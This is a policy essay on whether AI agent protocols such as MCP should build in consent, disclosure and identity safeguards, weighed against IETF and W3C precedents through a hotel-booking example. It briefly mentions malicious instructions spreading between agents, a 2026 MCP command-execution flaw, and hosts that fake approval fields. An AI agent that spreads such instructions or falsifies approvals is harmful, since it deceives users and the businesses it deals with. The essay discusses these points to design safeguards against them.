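Agent developers could easily avoid a burdensome rule. If MCP demanded a signed approval for every tool call, a developer might keep using an older version, or have the agent bypass MCP and book a hotel, for example, by filling in the form on the hotel's website. Developers don't always follow the current rules either. *AgentRFC* (2026), a security study of five agent protocols, points out that MCP servers are required to sanitize their tools' output, which means removing dangerous content. When the study was released in March 2026, MCP's own reference software kit didn't do this.

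This argument is strongest when a standard is new and has few users. Nottingham accepts in his 2023 essay that a widely adopted standard becomes mandatory in a sense, because everyone else follows it. In *Notes on networking standards and politics*, ten Oever (2019) likewise observes that companies often have to conform to a standard to trade, even where no law requires it. MCP's download figures suggest that it is close to that point, so its writers could probably ask for somewhat more without driving developers away.

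HTTP/2 also shows that a burdensome safeguard can spread when a few companies too important to ignore insist on it. For agents, those companies would be the makers of the most popular hosts, but they could just as easily refuse a safeguard. Nottingham recalls an engineer from a very large technology company announcing that its product wouldn't implement a specification, implying that the working group needn't bother with it. So when adoption is voluntary, the companies with the most users largely decide which safeguards are used.

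### Mandate and expertise

Engineers who design message formats were not elected to make value judgments for users, and they have no special insight into them. These judgments include the price at which an agent should stop and ask its user, and whether a parent may approve a teenager's purchase in advance.

Mueller and Badiei made the best-known argument of this kind in *Requiem for a Dream* (2019), a response to scholars and activists who hoped to secure human rights through the internet's technical design. They argue that human rights are "primarily a political and institutional accomplishment", and that the opposing view oversimplifies the relationship between technology and society. On this view, the hotel guest's protection from an unwanted charge would come mostly from consumer law, the card company's refund policy and a court that will hear the complaint, and a consent field would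 be worth little without them.

Badiei took the argument further with Fidler in *The Would-Be Technocracy* (2021), which looks at several older internet protocols, including the domain name system. They argue, in a passage Carpenter quotes with approval, that designing for human rights would require designers to have "a superhuman level of awareness" of their own unconscious motives and to work out which part of a protocol had caused which political effect.

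Nottingham's case for neutrality concerns legitimacy. A standards body has no electorate, so its authority rests on technical expertise and the success of its standards. During the HTTP/2 debate, he wrote that the IETF's method of rough consensus and running code gives no guidance on a political decision.

The other side can also lack expertise. Between 2014 and 2017, a research group attached to the IETF wrote guidelines for considering human rights in protocol design, published as RFC 8280. In the same mailing-list thread as Carpenter's post, the engineer John Levine complained that the group cared about free expression and anonymity but neglected other rights, such as protection of property and reputation. He also recalled a specification for sending credentials, for example when a bank registers for a service. Reviewers had misread it as a mandatory way for governments to track citizens.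 Levine was hostile to the group, but his first complaint would apply to anyone who writes values into a protocol, because which values get included depends on who attends the meetings.

The anthropologist Corinne Cath spent two years studying the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and interviewed 65 people. In *The Technology We Choose to Create*, she found a shared belief that engineers can't and shouldn't prescribe how people use their protocols. She treats that belief as a deliberate choice and part of the IETF's culture, not a technical necessity. In earlier work with the philosopher Luciano Floridi, she argued that standards work is inherently political and that the IETF has a moral obligation to foster human rights.

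Cath's findings explain why engineers resist, but they don't show that engineers have a mandate. A better answer to Mueller and Badiei is that a safeguard can be useful even if it doesn't secure anyone's rights by itself. Someone can agree that consumer law provides most of the protection and still want the booking message to include a record of approval, because the record would help a court.

Nottingham's example of cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a browser, also suggests that the answer depends on the case. He thinks technical design works well against tracking by third parties, because the browser can block their cookies and legal regulation has had trouble limiting the practice. He thinks law is better suited to limiting tracking by the site a person is visiting, because that site receives the person's data anyway and technical design works badly against it.

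### Writing rules for the agents of 2026

Saltzer and colleagues noticed that engineers often specify a communication system before anyone knows what applications will use it, which tempts them to "help" by adding more than necessary. Agent protocols are an extreme case. A rule that a person must confirm each tool call might suit an assistant that makes five calls an hour, but it would be useless for a team of agents that makes thousands overnight. Developers who had to comply would probably automate the confirmations.

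At the July meeting, Grace Rachmany said that AI "moves and mutates fast" and asked how quickly the IETF could change course if it chose the wrong framework. Nottingham's 2023 essay suggests the change could be slow, because the internet can't have a "flag day" on which everyone switches to new rules at once, and engineers lose control of their code after people deploy it.

MCP's short history supports the first half of this argument, that early rules age badly. *Anumati*'s plan for announcing usage terms and Syed's proposed rule about tool calls both relied on a handshake that MCP dropped within months. But the same history counts against the second half, that early rules are hard to remove. MCP's maintainers removed the handshake in a single revision, less than two years after the protocol's launch. A consent rule that turned out badly might be as easy to remove, at least while a small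 group of maintainers can still make such changes.

Nottingham makes some of the best arguments for neutrality, but in his 2026 essay on agents he also makes one of the best against it, which is that waiting has a downside too. He concedes that constraints on agents would come "at a time when everyone is still exploring what AI is" and are easy to get wrong. He still wants a defined role for AI agents, with shared limits on the tools they can call, because browsers show what such limits can do for users. A browser gives every user the same terms with every website, and standards bodies negotiate those terms in the open. People who have to bargain with each site separately give up from exhaustion, as they do with cookie banners. He leaves open whether a public standards process or a company's platform should define the role of agents.

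### Neutral effects and neutral aims

People who argue about neutral protocols often confuse two claims. The first is that adopting a protocol doesn't favour any party over another, and the second is that protocol designers should try not to take sides.

The claim about effects is hard to defend. Ten Oever interviewed 39 people around the IETF and found opinions ranging from the view that only the use of a technology is political to the view that protocols are political by nature. The hotel booking example supports the second view, or something close to it. Without a disclosure field, the hotel can't tell an agent from an ordinary travel website, which helps the agent's maker and a guest whom the hotel would otherwise charge more. A mandatory field would help a hotel that wants to limit automated bookings. An optional field falls somewhere in between. No version of MCP would leave everyone's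 position unchanged.

Protocol designers could still try not to take sides, even when their decisions help one side. Nottingham took this position on HTTP/2. He called the choice about encryption essentially political and acknowledged that requiring it would disenfranchise companies that inspect traffic on their own networks. He didn't consider the alternative neutral either, since HTTP left the decision about encryption entirely to the server. He still concluded that a standard should let these parties contest the matter rather than settle it for them.

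Carpenter also separates the two claims, though less neatly. He calls the human rights consequences of protocols "undeniable" and quotes the IETF's declaration, in its mission statement, that neither the internet nor the IETF is value-neutral. But he considers human rights a problem for society, not for protocol designers, and denies that protocols are political artefacts. These positions are compatible with the mission statement, in which the IETF also disclaims any attempt to mandate or police the use of its standards.

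The end-to-end argument, the argument from voluntary adoption and the argument about early rules all concern whether a rule would work. They would hold even if every protocol favoured somebody, so critics who show that protocols have political effects haven't yet refuted the neutral position.

The other two arguments are weaker without the claim about effects. An omission is a choice that helps some parties and hurts others, and the argument from differing laws wrongly assumes that nobody has made it. The argument from mandate also counts against omission, since engineers who have no mandate to require disclosure have no mandate to obstruct it either. Leaving the field out of MCP obstructs disclosure because every hotel that wants to know whether it is dealing with an agent then has to agree on a private format with every host.

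## The case for building safeguards into protocols

People who want built-in safeguards accept that no version of MCP can treat everyone alike. They conclude that its designers should decide openly whom it protects, instead of leaving that to the companies that write the software at each end.

### Politics by design

The political theorist Langdon Winner gave this view its best-known defence in the essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). One example is a tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed from the late 1940s. The machine was expensive and made sense only on large farms. California had about 4,000 tomato growers in the early 1960s and about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. In Winner's account, the researchers wanted to harvest tomatoes more cheaply and were not plotting against small farmers or pickers,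 but their design largely determined who stayed in business. The essay's more famous example, of low road bridges that supposedly kept buses, and therefore poor people, away from Long Island's beaches, is weaker because later scholars disputed the story.

In *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argued that code regulates people alongside law, social norms and markets. He compared two university networks of the 1990s whose differences were not due to any law. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a socket and use the internet anonymously, while Harvard let only registered machines connect and could trace what they did.

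Winner's harvester shows that designers can change who wins and who loses without intending to, so good intentions don't excuse MCP's writers from examining the protocol's effects. The example doesn't show that they could predict those effects, or which effects they should want. Lessig's comparison even gives the neutral side some support, because both universities used the same internet protocols, which left anonymity open, and each university decided the matter for itself. Supporters of embedded safeguards therefore also have to show that hosts and hotels will handle consent and disclosure badly if the protocol leaves the decisions to them, or that they can't handle them alone.

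### What the IETF and the W3C have committed themselves to

*A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) declares that the IETF isn't neutral and names some of its values, including decentralised control, more power for users at the edge of the network, and shared resources. The IETF doesn't force anyone to use its standards, but Alvestrand expects anyone who claims to follow a standard to meet its requirements. That partly answers the complaint that a mandatory safeguard would impose engineers' values on the world. If MCP stated that hosts MUST ask before spending money, companies could still ignore MCP, but a company that advertised an MCP host would be promising customers that the host asks first. This answer becomes less convincing as MCP becomes harder to avoid.

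Nottingham, who also makes a case for neutrality, goes further in *The Internet is for End Users*. Writing in 2020 for the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a committee that looks after the IETF's long-term technical direction, he argues that IETF decisions should favour end users when their interests conflict with other parties'. If TripHelper's maker earns a commission on each booking and a confirmation screen reduces its sales, the IETF should side with the guest who wants the screen. The rule is less helpful when the guest wants to stay anonymous and the owner of a small guesthouse wants to know who is coming, because end users in his sense can be sellers as well as buyers. For such conflicts he recommends minimising harm and designing for the worst conditions, since a user who can be harmed "probably will be, somewhere". He also expects the IETF to stay deliberately neutral in some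 cases and let the parties contest the outcome.

General commitments like these are hard to apply to a message format. *Guidelines for Human Rights Protocol and Architecture Considerations*, by Grover and ten Oever, gives protocol designers a list of questions instead. It was published in 2024 as RFC 9620 and updates the guidelines in RFC 8280.

The guidelines include a question about what consent mechanisms the protocol defines or requires before it exposes personal data, and whether its designers expect consent to happen elsewhere. MCP's designers would have to answer that they expect the host application to handle it. The guidelines recommend no specific practices, so that answer would be enough, but someone would still have to write down that the host alone can decide to send a guest's name to a hotel.

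Other questions concern whether identifiers persist, whether people can reset them, whether the same one appears in several contexts, and whether it can be traced to a real person. A login token that works at only one hotel addresses these concerns fairly well. If TripHelper instead sent every hotel the same permanent number, hotels could pool their records and follow a guest from city to city. The same questionnaire therefore steers designers towards a consent mechanism and away from some kinds of disclosure.

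In the editors' draft of *Ethical Web Principles*, the W3C's Technical Architecture Group, which looks after the overall design of the web, undertakes to prevent or reduce the harm a new feature might do to society, and to put benefits to users ahead of benefits to developers and advertisers. The group's *Privacy Principles* (Berjon and Yasskin, 2025) rejects the idea of a neutral default. Some sets of privacy principles are more permissive than others, "but that does not make them neutral". It also says that a user agent, meaning a browser or other software that acts for a person on the web, should put that person's interests ahead of its maker's. An AI host fits this description well, and it fails to put the guest's interests first if it steers bookings towards hotels that pay commission.

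*Formal Objection (Proposed Statement review)*, from September 2024, argues that the draft privacy principles would concentrate power in browser makers, who have their own economic interests. The W3C endorsed the principles anyway the following May. The objection applies at least as well to agents, because a rule that makes hosts responsible for protecting consent gives more influence to the AI companies that make the hosts.

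These documents carry different weight:

| Document | Who stands behind it | Formal status |
|---|---|---|
| Alvestrand, RFC 3935 | The IETF's steering group, after review in the IETF; the IETF chair contributed it, not a working group | Best Current Practice |
| Nottingham, RFC 8890 | The IAB, by consensus | Informational; not an IETF standard |
| Grover and ten Oever, RFC 9620 | A research group attached to the IETF, by consensus | Informational; neither an IETF product nor a standard |
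| W3C, *Ethical Web Principles* | The W3C and its members | W3C Statement (December 2024), endorsed but not a formal standard |
| Berjon and Yasskin, *Privacy Principles* | The W3C and its members | W3C Statement (May 2025), endorsed but not a formal standard |

The mission statement is the only one of the five that went through the IETF's own approval, and it is also the vaguest. None of the five requires a working group to put a particular safeguard into a particular protocol. They also don't govern MCP or A2A, which belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the foundation's charter has no section on values.

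### Disclosure that no host can afford alone

The arguments specific to AI agents don't depend on what standards bodies believe. Much of the vocabulary for these arguments comes from *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares training a model to behave well with training drivers, and shared protocols with traffic lights and roundabouts, which make a road safer whoever is driving. The "agent infrastructure" it describes would attribute an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, shape how agents deal with others, and help people detect and undo harm.

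Suppose TripHelper announces in every request that it is an AI agent, while its competitors pass as ordinary travel websites. Some hotels block agents or quote them higher prices, so TripHelper's customers get worse results and leave. The hotels learn little, because most of the agents that visit them still don't announce themselves. Bucknall and colleagues describe the same problem in internet security, where a protection may cost little but brings each company almost no benefit until others adopt it too. If every company running an agent had to disclose it, none would be at a disadvantage for going first.

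This reasoning doesn't cover every safeguard. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, whereas tools for supervising an agent or reversing its actions help the company that installs them even if no others adopt them. TripHelper could add a confirmation screen on its own and advertise it. The case for a common rule is therefore much stronger for disclosure than for confirmation. There is still some case for a common rule on confirmation, because Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough supervision. An AI company may hesitate to let users restrict activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing advertisements.

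A disclosure rule would also need an incentive to comply, since agents can bypass MCP. Chan and colleagues suggest "agent channels", separate interfaces for agents that a service could make more attractive by allowing more requests per minute than its human interface does. They warn that this incentive might not last, because agents would soon get better at using ordinary websites.

Developers working separately also make mistakes that a shared design could prevent. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits passed the command for launching a local server straight to the operating system. An attacker who could alter a host's configuration could therefore run any program on that computer. One proposed fix would have let clients launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP assumes trusted configurations and that the host's developers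 are responsible for safeguards. This position is consistent with MCP's design, but under it many developers have to write the same protection separately, and some will get it wrong. However, according to Bucknall and colleagues, the fix would have broken the launch of every existing local server, and such changes become more disruptive as more people adopt a protocol.

Bucknall and colleagues also cite a study by Zhou and others of remote MCP servers that had a login. It found that 96.6% of them had flaws in how they handled one method of registering new clients. This is a reason not to leave difficult security work to each developer. But MCP's designers had chosen the method, so the finding is also a warning against protocols that call for something most developers can't do well.

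### People who never accepted the host's terms

TripHelper's user has agreed to its terms of service, and the hotel has chosen to run an MCP server, but other people affected by the agent have agreed to nothing. If the agent reserves refundable rooms at five hotels to keep its options open and cancels four on Friday afternoon, a traveller who found the town full on Thursday has missed out on a room because of a setting in a product they don't use. Nottingham deliberately defines an end user to include people in this position, such as a person in a photograph that someone else's software processes.

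The company behind an agent may never hear about such harm. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an agent passes malicious instructions to another company's agent, and the first company doesn't see what happens next. They propose a system through which people and agents could report incidents. For the hotels, this would work better if each booking identified a company that has to answer complaints.

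The disappointed traveller, however, neither sends nor receives messages, so no field in MCP protects that person directly. Hotels could help by charging agents a deposit, but they would need to know which customers were agents. The argument from third parties is good when the third party is a business or an agent at the other end of a connection. For bystanders, it is mostly a reason for somebody to make a rule, and a legislature may be better placed to do that than a protocol's maintainers.

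### Faster than anyone can object

Berjon and Yasskin call it "automation asymmetry" when one side collects and processes data automatically while the other has to protect itself by hand. They were writing about personal data on the web, but agents produce the same imbalance. An agent might send questions to 300 guesthouses in a minute, and each owner would have to read the message and decide what to do about it.

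Separate channels would also help if a malicious instruction began to spread from agent to agent. A booking service could close its agent channel for an hour while people kept booking through the website. Chan and colleagues also propose rollbacks, which are standard ways to void or undo what an agent has done, though some actions can't be undone. A hotel might let any agent's booking be reversed within the hour at no charge. Hotels would have reason to resist, since reversals make demand harder to predict, and guests might supervise their agents less if mistakes cost them nothing.

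Speed is an awkward argument for anyone who wants MCP to require a person's approval for every call. Berjon and Yasskin object that consent-based systems tend to increase "privacy labor", the work people do to make sure others handle their data properly. They prefer protective defaults and software that responds automatically to automated systems. By their reasoning, a limit that the guest sets once and the host enforces on every booking is better than forty confirmation screens.

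### From available to mandatory

Chan and colleagues don't go as far as supporters of embedded safeguards would like. They want "the ability (but not necessarily the requirement)" to link agents to legal identities, and they describe infrastructure as a platform on which others can build policies and norms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) draws on their work and takes a similar approach. It lists standardising agent protocols among the key challenges and describes tools for detecting and remedying harm as less mature, but it is a research agenda and doesn't call for mandatory fields.

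Syed's security rules and *Anumati*'s mandatory terms, both from 2026, impose obligations, but these address narrow problems that a developer can test for. Neither would require a host to show the guest a price.

### Empty compliance

A host can fill in an approval field without asking anyone. Chan and colleagues cite the discouraging precedent of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't carry out the checks it claimed to make. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a certificate, just as untrustworthy hosts would have more to gain from an approval field.

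Supporters can reply that a false statement is better than no statement. Under a mandatory rule, a host that booked a room without asking the guest would have to lie in the message, and the hotel would have a copy. If the guest later disputed the $372 charge, the hotel could produce the message, and the host would have to show when and how the guest approved. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that recording a user's explicit approval makes it easier to assess responsibility when an action harms someone. But the field depends on institutions outside the protocol, because the lie matters only if a court, a card company or a regulator is willing to act on it.

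Designers can also ask for things that the receiver can test. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a customer who doubts a programming agent can run software to check its code instead of trusting a certificate. A hotel can similarly check that a deposit has arrived, but not that a person looked at a screen, so empty compliance threatens consent more than most other safeguards. Making the field optional wouldn't solve the problem, because websites have often ignored voluntary privacy signals.

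### Accountability without names

Telling a hotel that the caller is an AI agent reveals almost nothing about the guest. Grover and ten Oever come close to ruling out any requirement that the agent also name the guest. They ask whether a protocol can help an injured party obtain a remedy without disproportionate harm to other people's privacy. In their view, enabling attribution to individuals is "most likely not consistent with human rights", because personal information in every message might identify an occasional wrongdoer but would expose everyone else. A hotel usually learns its guest's name anyway, but a rule that applied to all of MCP would also cover agents that contact a clinic or a newspaper's tip line, which often don't need a name.

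Chan and colleagues accept that a loss of anonymity could endanger people and discourage whistleblowers, and they don't think every use of agents should require a link to someone's identity. They add that the link need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can hand over a customer's details in a criminal investigation. Alternatively, the message could show only that some real person is responsible. An intermediary would keep the guest's name from the hotel, but not from a government that could compel the intermediary to disclose it.

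*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way to trace an agent when there is reason to, without a universal register or an identity in every message. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor then searches its records for that text. In tests on real agents, simple canaries made of particular words worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. For hostile users, the researchers designed canaries that depend on meaning and so survive paraphrasing. A user who filters or corrupts the text to remove one also makes the agent worse at its task.

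The method needs a vendor that keeps records and agrees to search them, so it probably wouldn't reach an agent that someone runs on a private computer. It also leaves the vendor able to look through its customers' activity. Still, the method weakens the case for putting the guest's name in a mandatory field, because a hotel could pursue a harmful agent without the name. The hotel would need an agreed way to send its request to the vendor, and some assurance that the vendor would respond.

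## The case for standardising mechanisms and leaving policy to others

A mechanism is the technical means of expressing or checking a choice, such as an agreed way for a hotel to ask a vendor about an agent. A policy is a rule about what the choice must be, such as a requirement that the vendor answer. Supporters of the third position want standards bodies to supply the mechanisms, so that everyone asks for consent, records it and checks identity in the same way. Companies, users and lawmakers would decide when anyone has to use the mechanisms.

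Standardising a consent field but leaving its use to others differs from neutrality because someone has to design the field deliberately, and from embedded safeguards because a message without the field is still valid. Programmers have separated mechanism from policy since at least 1975, when a paper on Hydra, an experimental operating system, described the idea. Hotel door locks work similarly. The lock can read any card, and the manager decides which cards open which doors.

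### Designing for people who disagree

The best-known argument for applying this idea to the internet is *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002). David Clark had also co-written the end-to-end paper. By 2002 the people on the internet no longer shared a goal. Music fans wanted to swap recordings against the wishes of rights holders, and employees tunnelled through their companies' firewalls. Clark and colleagues call this conflict the "tussle" and expect no final outcome, because each side keeps adapting the technology in response to the other.

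Their main principle is to let outcomes differ from place to place, since "rigid designs will be broken". A protocol that accepted only a new click for each purchase would be rigid, and many developers would get around it by having software do the clicking. An approval field that could hold either "a person approved this price" or "a standing limit covers it" would work in both countries, and the hotel would know which kind of approval the host was reporting.

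They also recommend keeping separate disputes in separate modules, even where this is less efficient. Domain names, for example, both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes spilled into the system for finding computers. With agents, people disagree about at least three things: whether the caller is an agent, whom it acts for, and whether that person approved the action. One credential could cover all three, but then a guesthouse that only wanted to turn away bots would collect the name of everyone it let in.

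Using an existing field for a second purpose causes similar trouble. The internet's designers gave each packet of data a separate marking for the quality of service it needed, so that networks wouldn't infer this from the application. If networks had relied on the application, users would have had a reason to disguise one application as another. If hotels used the software name in `clientInfo` to spot agents, developers would start sending false names, and the field would become useless for tracing faults.

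Another principle is to let every party choose whom it deals with. Email users, for example, can pick a mail server with good spam filtering. A guest could choose which company vouches for an approval, and the hotel could choose which companies to trust. Clark and colleagues concede that choice can burden inexperienced users. They expect other companies to rate services or supply software that is already configured. A consumer organisation could publish a set of spending limits that a guest loads into the host in one step.

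For disputes about anonymity, they suggest a compromise modelled on caller ID. Callers can block their number, and recipients can refuse blocked calls. An agent could likewise decline to name its user, as long as it couldn't hide that it was declining.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their approach isn't neutral, writing that "there is no such thing as value-neutral design". They favour giving users choice because it drives competition. To the objection that this is a bias towards the little guy, they reply that people use computers for unpredictable purposes, so a network should constrain them as little as possible. That is a reasonable value, but it gives little guidance when a guest and the owner of a small guesthouse want opposite things.

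### Extensions, profiles and the OAuth group

MCP already has a general way to add optional mechanisms to its core protocol. Its July 2026 revision made these extensions an official part of the standard. Alexander (2025) proposed them in *Extensions* to allow experiments without forcing every developer to adopt the results. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* requires every extension to be off by default and lets software development kits conform to MCP without supporting any. The client lists the extensions it supports in each request. If only one side supports an extension, that side must either fall back to the core protocol or, if the extension is mandatory, reject the request. A hotel can therefore require a particular extension for bookings.

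The same core protocol can support opposite policies on whose consent is needed. Normally, each employee who connects a work tool over the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has to approve access to each server. With MCP's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, which became stable in June 2026, the employer decides once, through the system that already handles staff logins, and the employee never sees a consent screen for an individual server.

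The Agentic AI Foundation's *Building Trust Into the Protocol* describes a proposal from Bloomberg, a financial company, for "interceptors", standard points at which a company's own code can inspect an MCP message and block or alter it. Bloomberg would use them to stop leaks of non-public information, and another company could apply different rules at the same points.

A sector can also write a profile, which narrows an existing standard by making some of its options compulsory and removing others. The clearest example is *FAPI 2.0 Security Profile* (Fett, Tonge and Heenan, 2025), which builds on OAuth, the web's usual method for letting one program access a user's account on another without the password. FAPI turned many of OAuth's options into requirements, first for finance and then for other sensitive data. For example, an authorization server must reject a login request unless the client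 has first sent it the details directly. Anyone can write a narrower profile, but it can't drop FAPI's mandatory rules.

FAPI is much stricter about cryptography than about consent. Clients may begin a login only with the user's "explicit or implicit consent", and the server "should", rather than "shall", give the user enough information to decide. A profile like FAPI can therefore make optional features mandatory without defining what counts as consent.

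Similar profiles for agents are at an early stage. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) combines existing OAuth mechanisms to identify an agent, obtain the user's consent and limit the authority the agent can pass on. *well-known MCP Commerce Profile* (Soden and Walker, 2026) proposes a profile of MCP for commerce. Both are individual drafts and have no official standing.

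The IETF has officially backed work on the underlying mechanisms. Its *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the OAuth group's first new charter since January 2016, commits the group to developing "new mechanisms or/and extensions" for agents that act for users, including agents that work across several organisations' systems. The charter doesn't specify when an agent must ask for permission. During the IETF review in May, Mohamed Boucadair asked whether the group meant to work out the specifics of such arrangements, and the approved charter lists none.

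Mohamad Khalil Yossif, writing on the group's mailing list, wanted the group to cover cryptographic evidence of authority produced at the moment of a sensitive action. In the hotel example, this might be a signed approval of one room at $372. In an exchange quoted by Cooley (2026), Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, who was helping to revise the charter, replied that the problem seemed to be in scope even before the revision, but that Yossif's document wasn't a specification.

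The draft charter of the proposed agentproto group similarly includes user confirmation but, according to IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026), excludes the design of the confirmation screen. Mirja and Henk have proposed a separate IETF group on keeping records of what agents do and who delegated the work to them.

### One message format, three policies

Suppose hotels and hosts agree on an extension for bookings. It is fictitious, but it follows MCP's naming rules and adds three optional fields to the booking call:

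```
"_meta": {
  "clientCapabilities": {
    "extensions": { "com.example/booking-facts": {} }
  },
  "com.example/booking-facts": {
    "automated": true,
    "actsFor": "withheld",
    "approval": {
      "offer": "double-0417",
      "total_usd": 372,
      "basis": "person"       <-- or "standing-limit"
    }
  }
}
```

A bank lets its staff use agents to book business trips, but its policy requires a person to approve every purchase. The bank checks this at its own gateway. If `approval` is missing or based on a standing limit, the gateway stops the call and the host has to ask the employee. The hotel never receives the blocked request.

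A hobbyist writes an agent and tells it to book anything under $400. The agent doesn't support the extension, so it sends none of the three fields. A hotel with no policy of its own falls back to core MCP and books the room.

A third policy comes from a country that requires AI agents to disclose themselves. The law has to require every caller to set the `automated` field to true or false, because hotels can't tell whether a call without the field comes from an agent or an ordinary travel website. Hotels there reject any call that omits the field, including the hobbyist's, and return an error that names the missing extension. The hobbyist can add support for the extension or book in another country.

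| Who sets the policy | If `approval` is missing | If `automated` is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, at its gateway | Stops the call until the employee approves | Lets the call through |
| Hobbyist, in a home-made agent | Sends the call anyway | Sends the call anyway |
| Country, through its hotels | Hotel books the room | Hotel rejects the call |

These policies can also combine. When a bank employee books a room in the country that requires disclosure, the bank's gateway checks one field and the hotel checks another, and MCP's maintainers don't have to take a view on either rule. If the hotel doesn't support the extension, it ignores the fields, but the bank's check still works because it happens before the message leaves the bank.

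The host fills in these fields, so they can still be false, although signed payment mandates would make approvals harder to fake.

### Fields that nobody fills in

The most practical objection is that developers often leave out optional safeguards. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 host applications with public code on GitHub, using a language model to classify most of them. Only 37.2% made the user approve a tool call before it ran. NextChat, one of the others, sends the model's request straight to the tool and only logs it.

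The study doesn't cover closed-source hosts, and it measures what applications do on the user's screen, not whether they fill in a field. But MCP recommends confirmation prompts, so an optional consent field might be used even less. The study also found that 90.8% of the applications kept some log of tool use and 77.2% let users switch servers or tools on and off. Developers evidently do build optional controls, perhaps most readily those that help them find bugs.

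Login is optional in MCP too. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers, 40.55% of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, but one was a company's internal customer database, which exposed more than 5,000 records by mistake. Making a safeguard optional suits operators who don't need it, but it also lets an operator with sensitive data forget to use it.

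Clark and colleagues had seen this problem with the internet's quality-of-service markings, which never became a service that users could rely on across networks. Providers would have had to pay for new equipment with no guarantee of extra revenue. Users could mark their data but could not send it through a provider that honoured the marks. Clark and colleagues concluded that the designers had left out both a reward for providers and a way for users to choose a different one.

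Their diagnosis fits MCP's extensions fairly well. In May 2026, Model Context Protocol's volunteer-maintained *Extension Support Matrix* showed that all eight listed clients supported the extension for interactive interfaces and none supported either authorization extension. A month later, Anthropic and Visual Studio Code announced support for the employer-controlled login, as did Asana, Figma and several other companies that run servers. Employers, who buy this software, wanted central control.

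Hotel guests have much less leverage. An approval field might spread if card companies sided with hotels that could produce a record of approval in a dispute. Getting hosts to disclose is harder, because the first to do so loses business. A legislature could require disclosure, as California has required websites to honour a browser's privacy signal. If nobody with such power acts, the field stays empty and the result is much the same as under a neutral protocol.

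### Policies that no field can carry

Clark and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, that "mechanism bounds the range of choice". If the `approval` field didn't record how approval was given, hotels couldn't tell whether a person had clicked to approve or the agent had relied on a standing limit. A country that wanted to require a click would then have no standard way for hotels to check for one. MCP already favours some policies in this way. An employer can use a standard extension to approve servers for all its staff, but a guest who wants to show a hotel exactly what they agreed to needs a private arrangement between the MCP host and the hotel.

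Supporters of separating mechanism from policy reply that even an incomplete separation is useful, because it keeps one dispute from disrupting the rest of the system. People could argue about disclosure for years without delaying work on logging in. MCP's extension rules also let anyone who owns a web domain define an extension under that name, so leaving a field out of the standard doesn't prevent people from adding it.

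A private extension is of little use until the other side supports it, though, and the core maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have the final say on which extensions become official. Participants also influence which mechanisms exist. MCP's *Financial Services Interest Group* is open to anyone and takes no positions on regulation, but it especially welcomes regulated institutions and studies what they need to know about a tool call, while hotel guests have no such group. Even when a standard leaves policy to others, somebody therefore still decides whose policies will be easy to carry out.

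### Fields that governments can compel

Once the `actsFor` field exists, a government could order every host to put the user's legal name in it, the kind of repressive use Carpenter pointed out. Without the field, the government would first have to make each host build one.

Clark and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a government with a state-run internet provider refuses to carry encrypted data. They expect the government to win, but think the technology still achieves something by forcing the government to state its policy openly. They write that making the choice public "is about all that technology can do". This is less reassuring in the case of agents, because a government could pressure a few large hosts in private.

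Keeping the disputes separate gives better protection. Because `automated` and `actsFor` are different fields, a country that only wants disclosure can require it without also collecting names. Clark and colleagues also oppose a single worldwide identity system, preferring a framework that lets people identify themselves in different ways, such as by role. A hotel might then accept "a guest who has paid a deposit", and the message would contain no name for a government to collect.

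None of this stops a government determined to get names. Designers who consider that risk too great can leave `actsFor` out of the extension, but then hotels can't use it against fraud either.

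## What happened when the IETF took or refused a stance

In 2000 the IETF refused to design features for wiretapping. That decision would be a precedent for designers who left `actsFor` out of a booking extension because governments might abuse it. Between 1996 and 2018, the IETF had to decide at least six times, including this one, whether to take a side on surveillance, consent or encryption. The results are a fair test of the claim that a standards body can't maintain a position on values, or shouldn't try.

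### Encryption limits

In the mid-1990s several governments wanted to restrict encryption. Some controlled its export, and some allowed only short keys, which are easier to guess. Others wanted key escrow, in which a government or another third party keeps a copy of every private key. The IAB and the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the committee that approves the IETF's standards, opposed all of these policies in a joint statement, RFC 1984 (IAB and IESG, 1996).

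Most of their reasons were technical. If one country can break a short key, so can other countries and well-funded criminals. A store of escrowed keys gives attackers a new target, and a criminal can defeat the scheme by encrypting a message privately before applying the approved method. They worried most about signature keys, because anyone with a copy can impersonate the owner. A customer who regretted a purchase could then blame the escrow centre, and a defendant could accuse the government of forging evidence. But they also claimed that the restrictions would bring police only a "marginal or illusory benefit", a subject on which engineers have no special authority.

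Governments didn't give way, and in IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) the two committees deplored new export limits under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on arms and sensitive technology. IETF standards also accommodated such limits. Version 1.0 of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, came out in 1999. It required a strong method but also listed optional ones with 40-bit keys that American companies could export. Many servers kept the weak options long after the United States relaxed its rules, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could make some browsers use them.

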